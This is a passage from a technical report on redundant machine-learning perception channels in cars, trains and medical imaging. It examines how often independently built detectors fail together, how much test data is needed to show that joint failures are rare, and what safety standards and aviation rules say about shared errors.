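| One damaged | 9 | 89 to 119 |
| Two undamaged | 0 | – |
| One undamaged, one damaged | 6 or 7 | 64 to 66 |
| Two damaged | 9 | 64 |
| Three undamaged | 0 | – |
| Two undamaged, one damaged | 0 | – |
| One undamaged, two damaged | 5 or 7 | 272 to 335 |
| Three damaged | 8 | 187 |

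(Where a row gives two numbers, the researchers tried more than one combination of detectors.)

With three detectors, the system tolerated damage to one of them in all 20 runs. With two detectors, one of them damaged, the car crashed in 13 of 20 runs, and the first collision came earlier than with a single damaged detector. This is probably because the car started close behind the other vehicle and kept its previous speed whenever the detectors disagreed.

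The same response would be dangerous with two detectors trained on different data, because the car would ignore any cyclist that only one of them found.

The experiment contained no errors caused by training for a second detector to catch, because each undamaged detector completed its ten runs alone without a collision. All the runs followed one short route, and the researchers looked only at collisions between vehicles.

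### Why identical copies would pass the same test

If Wen and colleagues had put three identical copies of the medium detector in the car and damaged one, the two undamaged copies would have drawn the same boxes in every frame and always outvoted the damaged copy. Detectors of different sizes can disagree about where a box belongs even when both are working. Identical copies should therefore do at least as well in this test, although they offer no protection against errors learned from data.

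The injected damage affects only one channel, as a bit flip would. It is also present in every frame, and a detector that fills each image with false boxes is much easier to notice than one that works well during the day but misses cyclists at night.

To inject a training-induced error, an experimenter should alter the dataset instead of the weights. The carmaker could delete every example of a cyclist at night from one copy of a good dataset, train a detector on the rest, and pair it with detectors trained on other data. A simulator would suit this experiment because it can produce as many labelled night scenes as the test needs.

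### Reloading the detectors every few seconds

A majority vote fails if damage accumulates until most of the detectors are faulty. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by periodically reloading each model from a protected copy, which they call rejuvenation.

They used the three sizes of YOLOv5 again and drove eight routes in four simulated towns, five times each with periodic reloading and five times without. A run lasted about 30 seconds. On average, each detector became damaged after eight seconds and stopped working after another 16. In both conditions, the system restarted detectors that had stopped. With periodic reloading, it also reloaded one that was still running every three seconds, favouring damaged ones. Each reload took half a second on average.

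The car crashed in 33 of 40 runs without periodic reloading and in none of the 40 runs with it. On one route the researchers also tried longer intervals between reloads, with five runs at each setting. The car crashed once at five seconds, twice at seven and three times at nine.

Reloading restores the weights that training produced, including any errors they contain. The driving test also had no run in which a single detector was reloaded, so it doesn't show how much the second and third detectors contributed.

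The study compares periodic reloading with adding networks in a calculation for traffic-sign classifiers, with damage after about 25 minutes on average and reloading every five minutes. The calculated reliability of a single network is 84.8% without periodic reloading and 92.0% with it. Three networks without periodic reloading reach 90.3%. Reloading one network therefore helped more than adding two, as one would expect when the main threat is damage that a clean copy repairs.

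### How often undamaged sign classifiers fail together

For that calculation, Wen and colleagues trained three networks with different architectures, AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet, on the same photographs of German traffic signs. This part of the study is more informative about redundancy against learned errors than the driving test is, because the researchers also recorded which images the undamaged networks got wrong. The published accuracies correspond to 504 errors for AlexNet, 881 for LeNet and 998 for ResNet50 on the 12,630 test images.

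They measured the overlap of two networks' error sets, $E_i$ and $E_j$, as

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{|E_i\cap E_j|}{\max(|E_i|,|E_j|)}$$

The average over the three pairs was 0.44. Since the larger error count in each pair is either 881 or 998, the two models in an average pair must have failed together on between 391 and 443 images. Independent errors would have produced an average of about 48 joint failures, so changing only the architecture left eight or nine times as many as expected by chance.

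The overlap also casts doubt on the study's reliability figure of 98.9% for three undamaged networks. The study counts the system as wrong when at least two of the three networks are wrong. An average pair fails together on 3.1% of the images, so the system must be wrong on at least that many. Its reliability can therefore be no higher than 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for AlexNet alone. The study calculated the published figure with a formula based on average error rates and overlap, but counting the votes directly would have been safer.

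### Traffic signs under attack

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* also varied only the architecture. The researchers trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same German signs, then sorted every possible confusion by its danger. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h is severe and counts ten times as much as a minor error, while mistaking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign is given no weight.

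They calculated a risk score for each network by multiplying each confusion's severity score by its frequency on half of the test images and adding up the results. Each network's weight was inversely proportional to its risk score. In the first test, EfficientNetB0 got 57% of the total weight, VGG16 30% and AlexNet 13%. The best-performing system multiplied each network's probabilities by its weight, added the results for each sign and chose the sign with the highest total.

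The attacks make small changes to the test images. The weaker attack takes a single step along the gradient, and the stronger one takes ten smaller steps. The table shows results for the smaller of two attack sizes. The severe error counts come from half of the test set, about 6,300 images.

| System | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy, one-step attack (%) | Accuracy, ten-step attack (%) | Severe errors, ten-step attack |
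|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3 | 93.0 | 46.9 | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 56.8 | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 55.5 | 118 |
| All three, majority vote | 97.9 | 97.7 | 61.7 | 338 |
| All three, weighted probabilities | 98.4 | 98.2 | 62.2 | 48 |

The study compares its combined systems with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks. Under the ten-step attack, weighted probabilities improve accuracy by 15 percentage points over AlexNet, but by about five points over VGG16, the most accurate single network under this attack. The drop in severe errors is more impressive, from 118 for EfficientNetB0 to 48.

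Majority voting produced nearly three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0 alone. This may be partly because the system used AlexNet's answer when no two networks agreed. A car could instead treat a three-way disagreement as a warning. On a second collection, of Arabic signs, majority voting was also less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone under the ten-step attack (91.0% against 92.1%). Using weighted probabilities instead gave 93.1%.

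Even the five-point gain is uncertain, because the researchers may not have tested the single networks and the combined systems on the same altered images. In a simpler version of the system, each network casts one weighted vote, so a network with more than half of the weight decides every result. On the unaltered German signs, this version matched EfficientNetB0 exactly in accuracy and in severe and minor errors, as it would if that network held more than half of the weight. It should have matched again under the ten-step attack, but its accuracy was 60.7%, five points higher than EfficientNetB0's. Perhaps the combined systems were tested on images made to fool a different network. An attack is usually weaker against a network it was not designed for, and this alone would make the combined systems look more robust.

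Combining the networks' weighted probabilities produced about 12 fewer errors than EfficientNetB0 on unaltered German traffic signs. Nobody retrained the networks to check whether EfficientNetB0 would make those extra errors again, so the study can't show whether they came from the training data or from chance variation in a single training run.

### Separate sensors

Car designers can also give each channel its own sensors. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, calls its version of this True Redundancy. One subsystem uses only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and the company intends each to perceive the road independently.

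Such subsystems must train on different data, because camera images and lidar distances have different forms. But both kinds of data can come from the same source. If the carmaker's drivers had recorded lidar along with their afternoon images, both datasets would lack cyclists at night. The five views of each digit in 3D-MNIST had the same limitation. The lidar detector would still have an advantage in the dark, because lidar supplies its own light and so records a cyclist in much the same way at night as by day. It would have no such advantage in detecting a cyclist carrying a mattress if neither dataset contained one.

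Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, make a similar distinction. Fog, darkness and sensor defects change how a familiar object appears, and the survey lists a backup sensor among the remedies for defects. In a "semantic shift", the object itself has unfamiliar attributes. Their examples are an overturned truck, and people in winter clothes seen by a detector trained in summer. They write that backup sensors cannot handle this kind of change.

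That is too strong for a sensor that only measures distance. The survey itself describes an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses, to check that it won't hit people. The robot would stop for a person in any coat because it doesn't need to recognise people. Ferreira and colleagues point out that in traffic, a car that stopped for everything it sensed would be too cautious to be useful, and a simple laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A separate sensor can therefore help with an unfamiliar object either by showing that something is there without recognising it, which causes needless stops, or by supplying data to a second learned detector, which may have gaps of its own.

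Like the ship's engine networks, channels that use different sensors differ in their inputs as well as their training. A good result would benefit the car's passengers, but it would not show how much two camera detectors would gain from different training data.

### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) designed a redundant camera system for freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The work is a design and a calculation, without a field test. The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. As an alternative, Gleirscher et al. suggest two differently trained networks, which could be a form of asymmetric redundancy.

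A module reports an obstacle if either of its two channels detects one, and if both do, it uses the shorter distance estimate. Prolonged disagreement between the channels counts as a fault. The full system has three such modules, which differ in training and software, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. Barring faults in the voters, the system can therefore miss an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

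The target is at most one missed obstacle in ten million hours. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that a train meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice in 24 hours. With independent errors, both channels of a module fail with probability $0.04^2=0.0016$, and the whole system fails at a rate of

$$\frac{2}{24}\times0.0016^3\approx3.4\times10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

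This is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would fail at a rate of about $1.3\times10^{-4}$ per hour, far short of it. (The paper gives $6\times10^{-5}$, which does not follow from its own figures.)

The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. Suppose all six channels miss one obstacle in 1,000 because it is so hard to see, such as a grey rock on grey ballast at dusk. The failure rate is then at least $\frac{2}{24}\times0.001$, or about $8\times10^{-5}$ per hour, which is over 800 times the target. To meet the target, all six channels must miss the same obstacle in no more than about one case in 830,000, however accurate they are on the rest.

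Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence, and they propose a test for it. For every test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. They then use a chi-squared test, a standard statistical check for association, to determine whether the two channels' sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the neural network on different data or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that channels that pass this test also miss obstacles independently.

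That conclusion doesn't follow, because channels that use different pixels can still fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee's coins illustrate. One channel might rely on a person's outline and the other on the colour of their jacket, and both might fail at dusk. The test could also reject good channels. If both correctly find a person on the left of one image and on the right of the next, the pixels they use will be related because both channels work. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would show more directly whether they fail together, but it would take many more images.

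They also propose a way to look for kinds of obstacle that the network has never learned to recognise. Developers draw random images from a large collection of obstacles until any kind above a chosen frequency would almost certainly have turned up. In a simplified version, a kind that makes up a share $p_u$ of the collection escapes $n$ independent draws with probability

$$(1-p_u)^n$$

If a kind of image makes up one in 10,000 of a collection, about 30,000 draws reduce the chance of drawing none to 5%. But the draws can only find images that are in the collection, which may have the same gaps as the training data.

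The calculation also covers only missed obstacles. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm on 1% of clear views, at least one would do so on about 6% of them, causing the train to brake. Gleirscher and colleagues do not estimate how often false alarms would occur.

### Five monitors for a brain-scan detector

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested redundancy on a commercial product's own errors. The Stanford group used five networks to monitor the product, which detects bleeding in CT scans of the head. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it for sale, and its maker discloses neither its architecture nor its training data. The group trained the five networks on 18,370 scans from a public collection that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) published for a 2019 competition.

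The five monitors have different architectures but were trained on the same scans, so they provide only same-data redundancy with each other. All five also started from weights trained on ImageNet's photographs. The commercial detector was probably trained on other scans, although its maker might have used the RSNA collection too.

The test used 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 of them with bleeding. The detector and the monitors each answered "bleeding" or "no bleeding".

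| Commercial detector's answer | All five monitors agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding", correct | 632 | 151 |
| "Bleeding", wrong | 21 | 39 |
| "No bleeding", correct | 847 | 697 |
| "No bleeding", wrong | 117 | 415 |

(The paper labels these counts "ICH positive" and "negative", for intracranial haemorrhage. They match the test set's totals only if the labels refer to the detector's answer, as they do here.)

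The commercial detector was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five monitors disagreed with it on 454 of those (77%), and all five repeated its error on the other 138. Because there are only two possible answers, models that are wrong on the same scan always give the same answer. The group notes that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give a doctor false confidence.

Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The detector alone missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds (40%) and gave false alarms on 4% of the scans without bleeding. Treating a scan as positive whenever any of the six networks flagged it would reduce missed bleeds to 9%, but it would raise false alarms to 47% of the scans without bleeding, a rate a hospital would be unlikely to accept.

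Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter rules for a warning. If the detector reports bleeding, they warn the radiologist when at most two of the five monitors agree. If it reports no bleeding, they warn only when all five disagree. They assumed that the radiologist always reads a flagged scan correctly. Where 30% of patients have bleeding, checking the flagged "no bleeding" answers improved accuracy by 3.4%, with needless checks on 1.1% of scans. Where 5% have bleeding, the improvement was 0.41% and the needless checks rose to 1.4%. Warnings about "bleeding" answers were worthwhile at every prevalence the group tried.

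### Did different training data catch the errors?

The detector is deterministic, so the 454 errors the monitors exposed are repeatable. Some may well have come from gaps in the commercial training data. But the monitors also had different architectures, and some of the missed bleeds may have nothing to do with training. Detectors of this kind usually compute a score and report bleeding when the score passes a threshold. The commercial detector missed many bleeds and raised few false alarms, as it would if its maker had set a high threshold. Lowering that threshold would catch more bleeds without a second model. The detector's score for each scan could help separate these explanations, but the product outputs only its answer and the suspicious slices of the scan.

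In a second test, the group knew all the training data. It took the detector that came second in the RSNA competition, retrained it on half of the RSNA scans, and trained the monitors on the other half. The results were similar. This shows that the monitors can work without sharing scans with the detector, but both halves come from one collection and share its selection and labelling, and the architectures again differed. To isolate the effect of the separate scans, the group would also need monitors trained on the same half as the detector.

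For the commercial detector, monitors trained on more scans were generally better at finding errors, but they improved little beyond about 10,000 scans. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans from an unusual group of patients might therefore struggle to train a useful second model on those alone. Using four or five monitors usually worked better than using fewer.

The 138 errors that all six networks shared mostly involved very faint bleeding, or calcifications, tumours and other features that look like blood. Agreement was highest for large bleeds. Types of bleeding that are easy for one developer's product to detect also tend to be easy for others. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies, found that bleeding within the brain tissue was the easiest type to detect for both research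 and commercial systems, and that bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer membrane was the hardest overall. In the theory of joint failure, this suggests a positive covariance between developers, although averages by type cannot show whether two systems miss the same patients.

### Errors that only follow-up can reveal

Radiologists are a second channel with very different training. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compares them with another commercial detector, made by Aidoc, on 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals. When the radiologists and the software disagreed, a specialist decided which was right. The software missed 33 bleeds that the radiologists found, and the radiologists missed 29 that the software found.

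Many of the bleeds the software missed were under the top of the skull or in the fluid-filled space around the brain, while 85% of the radiologists' misses occurred outside regular working hours. Tiredness or thin staffing may explain the radiologists' misses at those hours, and neither affects software. The two therefore complement each other, at least on the bleeds that one of them found.

The study could not measure how many bleeds the software and the radiologists both missed, because the specialist reviewed only the cases on which they disagreed. The published miss rates, 12.4% for the software and 10.9% for the radiologists, are shares of the 267 bleeds that at least one of them found. If both had missed another 30, the true rates would be about 21% and 20%, and the comparison would not show it. A carmaker that labels only the frames on which its two detectors disagree would likewise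 fail to count the objects that both missed.

Breast screening offers a way around this, because a cancer that everybody missed may show up months or years later. Researchers could run several vendors' mammography systems on the earlier images and record which systems missed each cancer. This would measure joint failures between products that separate companies trained, although researchers would still need to find out whether the companies had bought images from the same hospitals.

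### What each study changed

| Study | What differed between the models | Training-induced error caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving, 2024 | Size, injected damage | No, undamaged detectors never crashed |
| Simulated driving with reloading, 2025 | Size, injected damage | Not tested |
| Traffic signs in the reloading study, 2025 | Architecture, injected damage | Not tested |
| Traffic signs under attack, 2025 | Architecture | Unknown, a few errors corrected |
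| Driverless trains, 2023 | Image-processing method, training, software | No experiment |
| Brain scans, commercial detector, 2025 | Architecture, probably data and threshold | Possibly, cause of errors unknown |
| Brain scans, competition detector, 2025 | Architecture, halves of one dataset | Possibly, cause of errors unknown |

None of these studies changed only the training data. Doran and Reif changed only the data in tests on digits, as did Gottschalk and colleagues in tests on letters and small photographs, but both groups split a single dataset, so their models' training data came from the same source.

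## Showing that joint failures are rare enough

Before the carmaker sells a car with two detectors, a safety assessor has to decide whether both detectors miss the same cyclist rarely enough. Testing this directly takes an enormous number of inputs when failures are rare. Redundancy appeals to assessors because it seems to reduce that number.

Suppose both detectors may miss the same cyclist in at most one encounter in 1,000. If the true rate $p$ were exactly that, the chance of seeing no joint miss in $N$ independent encounters would be $(1-p)^N$. The assessor wants this chance to be no more than some small number $\alpha$, usually 5%, so that an unsafe pair is unlikely to pass by luck. For small $p$ this requires

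$$N\ge\frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the test needs about 3,000 encounters without a joint miss.

If their failures were independent, two detectors that each miss one cyclist in 32 would both miss the same cyclist about once in 1,000 encounters. Showing that a detector misses no more than one in 32 takes only 117 encounters, even after halving $\alpha$ because the assessor now makes two claims at once. Both detectors can be tested on the same 117 encounters, so the assessor relies on the assumption of independence in place of the other 2,900.

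### From 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million

Gottschalk and colleagues did the same calculation for deaths on German roads. In 2019 there were 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres driven, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their best case assumes that automated cars have to be ten times safer than people, that perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and that one labelled frame for every ten metres is enough, because closer frames show nearly the same scene. Perception may then cause one death in 5 billion kilometres. At 100 frames per kilometre and 95% confidence, a direct test needs

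$$3\times(5\times10^{9})\times100=1.5\times10^{12}$$

frames without a fatal failure. Labelling 1.5 trillion frames at about 78 cents each would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. In their worst case, with stricter targets and 99.99% confidence, the number rises to 23,000 trillion frames. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce these numbers by a factor of roughly 100.

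If two channels fail independently, each can fail as often as once in about 71,000 kilometres, because the chance that both fail in the same kilometre is then one in 5 billion. Showing that a channel meets this rate takes 26 million frames without a failure. With a separate test set for each channel, the total is 52 million frames. The direct test needs about 29,000 times as many.

This figure depends on treating each kilometre as one trial. If each frame is a trial instead, the same formula gives 5.2 million frames, because the square root of a failure rate depends on the unit. The direct test needs 1.5 trillion frames either way. An assessor given a calculation that assumes independence should therefore ask how much driving counts as one trial, and why the channels' failures should be independent over that stretch.

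The calculation also treats every failure as a fatal accident. A cyclist usually appears in dozens of frames, and failing to detect them in one frame is mostly harmless. The numbers are useful for comparing strategies, but a carmaker can't use them to decide how many images to buy.

### The cost of a small correlation

If two accurate channels each have error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both fail together at a rate of about $\rho p+p^2$. Gottschalk and colleagues consider a correlation of 0.01, which they note is rarely found in nature. The first term is then so much larger than the second that each channel is allowed to fail only once in 50 million kilometres, instead of the once in 71,000 kilometres that would be enough if the errors were uncorrelated.

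The table gives the requirements for their best case. The last row was calculated for this report, using the correlation of about 0.6 that they measured between their most diverse classifiers.

| Basis of the safety claim | Failures allowed | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system tested directly | One in 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | One in 71,000 km for each | 52 million |
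| Two channels, correlation 0.01 | One in 50 million km for each | 37 billion |
| Two channels, correlation 0.6 | One in 3 billion km for each | 2.2 trillion |

At a correlation of 0.6, testing the channels separately takes more frames than testing the whole system. The two approaches take the same number of frames at a correlation of about 0.4. If both channels use the same labelled frames, the requirements in the bottom three rows halve, but 1.1 trillion frames is not much more practical than 1.5 trillion.

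A third channel helps less than one might hope. If the third channel's failures also have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two, the requirement falls from 37 billion frames to about 6 billion. (The paper gives 5.04 billion, apparently because it exchanged the correction factors for its best and worst cases.)

The test that would be sufficient if the channels failed independently is also very unlikely to show that they don't. Suppose two channels each fail once in 71,000 kilometres and their errors have a correlation of 0.01. The pair then fails together about 700 times as often as the target allows. If both channels process the same 522,000 kilometres of driving, the distance that 52 million frames represent, the expected number of joint failures is 0.07, so there is a 93% chance of seeing none.

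### Proving that the correlation is low

An engineer could try to rescue the shortcut by measuring the correlation and showing that it is negligible. Gottschalk and colleagues work out how much data this takes if the true correlation is zero. By a standard result from the statistician Ronald Fisher, a correlation measured on $N$ inputs will then usually lie within about $z/\sqrt{N}$ of zero, where $z$ depends on the confidence required. To preserve most of the benefit of independence, the correlation has to be no larger than each channel's own failure rate, which is $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$ if $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the rate that the whole system may have. Setting $z/\sqrt{N}\le\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$ gives

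$$N\ge\frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

This has the same form as the direct test, with $z^2$ in place of $-\ln\alpha$. The paper gives $z^2$ as 2.706 for 95% confidence and 13.831 for 99.99%. Those values are for a one-sided limit, which bounds the correlation only from above, but the paper's formula is for a two-sided interval, which requires 3.84 and 15.14. In the best case, the two-sided interval needs 1.9 trillion frames and the one-sided limit 1.35 trillion, compared with 1.5 trillion for testing the system directly. A one-sided limit would be enough for safety, because a negative correlation makes joint failures rarer. Even so, proving that the correlation is low enough saves at most about a tenth of the frames.

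This is expected, because evidence about the correlation between rare errors comes mostly from joint failures. If each channel fails at rate $p$, independent channels fail together at rate $p^2$, and a correlation equal to $p$ raises this to about $2p^2$. Distinguishing these rates requires enough data to contain several joint failures. Even 1.9 trillion frames would contain only about four joint failures if the channels were independent, so few that Fisher's approximation becomes crude.

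### Counting joint failures directly

The assessor can instead run both detectors on the same inputs and count how often both are wrong. If there are no joint failures in $N$ independent trials, the true rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. With one joint failure the limit is about $4.7/N$, and with two it is about $6.3/N$. These limits require no assumption about the correlation or about either detector's own error rate.

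A pair has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. The carmaker needs 3,000 encounters without a joint miss to show that both detectors miss the same night cyclist less than once in 1,000 encounters. A pair whose true joint miss rate is one in 2,000 meets the target but passes only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about one in 28,000. The carmaker can plan a longer test that allows one joint miss, but it has to decide this beforehand, because testing until the result looks good would invalidate the limit.

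The trials also have to be independent. If a camera records 30,000 frames of 300 cyclists, the frames are not independent trials, because a detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. Counting each cyclist as one trial raises the limit from 0.01% to 1%. Even 300 may be an overcount if the cyclists all rode down the same street on two evenings.

A developer who knows where the danger lies can save a great deal of labelling. If the test divides driving into conditions, with $w_s$ the share of inputs in condition $s$ and $p_s$ the joint failure rate there, the overall rate is

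$$p=\sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

In the invented example, night cyclists and similar scenes make up 2% of inputs. If the models never fail together on 1,000 independent scenes of this kind, their joint failure rate in such scenes is below 0.3%, so these scenes add at most 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample would have to contain 50,000 inputs to include 1,000 such scenes. By testing only these scenes, the carmaker avoids labelling the other 49,000 inputs. However, the limit of 0.006 points depends on the 2% being accurate. For a van that meets such scenes in 10% of its inputs, the same test result gives a limit of 0.03 percentage points.

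These limits apply only to the two trained models tested. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov warn in *Mitigating potential deviations* that retraining a network can improve its average performance while introducing new errors. If the carmaker retrains either detector, the pair needs a new test. That test needs fresh images if the developers used the old ones to correct mistakes.

### A test set that looks for the shared gap

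Two models can fail together only on inputs that the first model gets wrong, and a test set from the same source as that model's training data contains few of them. If the carmaker tests both models on 30,000 independent weekday afternoon images and finds no joint failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 0.01%, but only for weekday afternoons.

Mixing test images from both sources is better, since each half can expose the other model's gaps. But the mixed test set will still miss any gap that the sources share. For example, if neither the drivers nor the street cameras recorded during snowfall, it will contain no snow.

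Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a more systematic search. They borrow the idea from software testing, where a good test case is one that can reveal a defect. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the test data, such as how many combinations of driving conditions it covers, and identify the kind of defect that the measure can reveal.
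2. Measure the existing test set and collect new images if it falls short.
3. Run the model on the new images. If its performance drops, the images have found something useful.
4. Repeat with another measure that targets a different kind of defect.

For the carmaker, coverage could mean that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. With three levels of light, three kinds of weather, three kinds of road and four kinds of road user, there are 108 full combinations but only 63 pairs. Each image covers six pairs, so a small collection can cover them all. The carmaker would have found its gap immediately, because the pair "cyclist" and "night" would have been missing. Checking coverage would not reveal a lack of mattress images, because "mattress" isn't on the list. One image of a pair is also far too few to estimate how often the detectors fail on it, so after using coverage to decide where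 to look, the carmaker needs hundreds of images from each doubtful condition.

Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a stop-sign recogniser and on a network that marks railway track in images. Performance fell on the enlarged test sets, as they had hoped. Each trial used a single model, so they did not search for joint failures. With two detectors, the third step should be to count the images that both get wrong, because a drop in one detector's accuracy may come only from images that the other gets right.

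Some of the most useful test images will come from people who did not help collect either training set. A delivery company that drives at night could lend its dashcam recordings, and police accident reports could show which conditions are missing. The carmaker can also use later frames to label earlier ones. If a cyclist becomes visible only ten metres ahead, an annotator can play the video backwards and mark where the cyclist was when both detectors reported an empty road.

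Images from such a search can't be used directly in the $3/N$ formula, because they were chosen for being difficult. The carmaker therefore needs two test sets, one built to find failures and another sampled at random from ordinary driving or a known share of it. According to Sahu and Carlan, current standards give little help with either. ISO 21448, for example, requires datasets to be good approximations of the real world but offers no practical guidance on collecting them.

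### Rules for road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets developers meet one strict requirement with two redundant elements that each meet a less strict one. For example, a requirement at level D can become two at level B if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Part 9 of the standard (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2018) contains the rules for this decomposition, a clause on analysing dependent failures, and an annex with a framework for identifying them.

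For a pair of detectors, the analysis of dependent failures would have to include the training data. But Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning systems and excludes their nominal performance. A detector that misses a cyclist at night because its dataset had none is not obviously malfunctioning, since it does what it learned to do. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where a function is inadequate for its task without being faulty. A carmaker that divides a requirement between two detectors under ISO 26262 alone could therefore overlook the most important failures, those caused by gaps that both training datasets share.

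The 2018 edition of Part 9 is still current. ISO is preparing a third edition, and comments on its second working draft of Part 9 closed in March 2026. The software part of *Road vehicles*, Part 6, has already reached the later stage of draft international standard.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers inadequate outputs of AI components as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults, so a model's failure to recognize cyclists at night falls within its scope. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

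For safety functions in general, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, describes risk factors and methods for three situations: AI that carries out a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It is a technical report and imposes no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to impose them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, the first part of TS 22440 will contain requirements on methods, techniques and architectures, to be used alongside existing safety standards. The committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives examples of application, and voting on it closed in April 2026.

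The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, concluded that there was no generally agreed body of knowledge on what makes a process for assuring AI safety sufficient. Several of the documents above have appeared or advanced since. But an assessor still can't determine whether channels are independent by counting them, because decomposition depends on a case-by-case analysis of what they share.

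### Rules for aircraft

Aviation regulators have thought longer about errors shared by several channels. Their rules say that a single failure in a large aircraft must not be catastrophic, but authorities in Europe, the United States, Brazil and Canada had applied this differently to shared development errors. Their experts met from February 2022 to April 2025 to agree on a common approach, which the Certification Management Team set out in *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*.

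In this approach, a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation can be a common cause of failure. It stays hidden in a certified system until particular conditions trigger it, just as the carmaker's detector works by day and fails at night. The team also notes that the industry assesses such errors qualitatively, which has made it hard to apply consistent criteria. Authorities and manufacturers have repeatedly debated whether careful development is enough or whether the design has to tolerate errors.

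Its report treats diversity as one way to make a design tolerant. Where some exposure to shared errors remains, it discusses service history, simplicity, extensive testing and crew intervention as possible justifications. Most of these would be hard to use for two neural networks, because the networks are not simple and each retraining makes it less clear how much of their service history still counts. The justification therefore has to come mostly from testing, which has the data requirements described above.

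The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules for AI. Its proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each area of aviation. The latest final version of EASA's guidance, Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper, dates from March 2024. A draft of Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may not be present during the operation.

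In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants. They include how the applicant selected, labelled and protected its datasets, whether the data are representative, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions. These questions are about one AI system at a time. For a redundant pair, a regulator would have to ask both developers and compare their answers, because two datasets can each look representative and still lack the same rare case.

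### Guidance on choosing diverse training data

Bloomfield and colleagues are more explicit about redundancy in their guidance, published by the University of York. They tell developers of automated vehicles not to assume that failures are independent and, where possible, to use experimental data to assess how correlated they are. They recommend different training sets, model architectures and development platforms, and a testing team independent of the developers. They also ask developers to weigh the benefit of diversity against the added complexity and the additional openings for an attacker.

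The guidance says little about how to choose a second training set. It lists "training data sets" but gives no criteria for deciding whether two of them are different enough, and the research it cites gave little practical advice either. A carmaker could therefore follow the recommendation as written by splitting one dataset in half and claiming to have used diverse training sets.

### Tracing the origins of each channel

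An audit can narrow the search by establishing what the two channels have in common before anyone runs a test. The auditor traces back everything that shaped each detector until reaching either a source they share or people and recordings with no connection to each other.

| Part of the history | Records to compare | Follow-up if the channels share it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Places, hours, seasons, cameras, rules for keeping or discarding footage | Test conditions that neither source covers |
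| Labels | Annotators, instructions, models that suggested labels | Have outsiders relabel a sample under new instructions |
| Pretrained parts | Backbone, version, the data it was trained on | Replace it in one channel and count joint failures again |
| Suppliers | Subcontractors, bought datasets, development tools | Ask for the same records one level further back |
| Test set | Who recorded, selected and labelled the images | Repeat part of the test on images from another party |

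The test set belongs in the audit because test labels that repeat a mistake from both training sets would hide the detectors' shared error.

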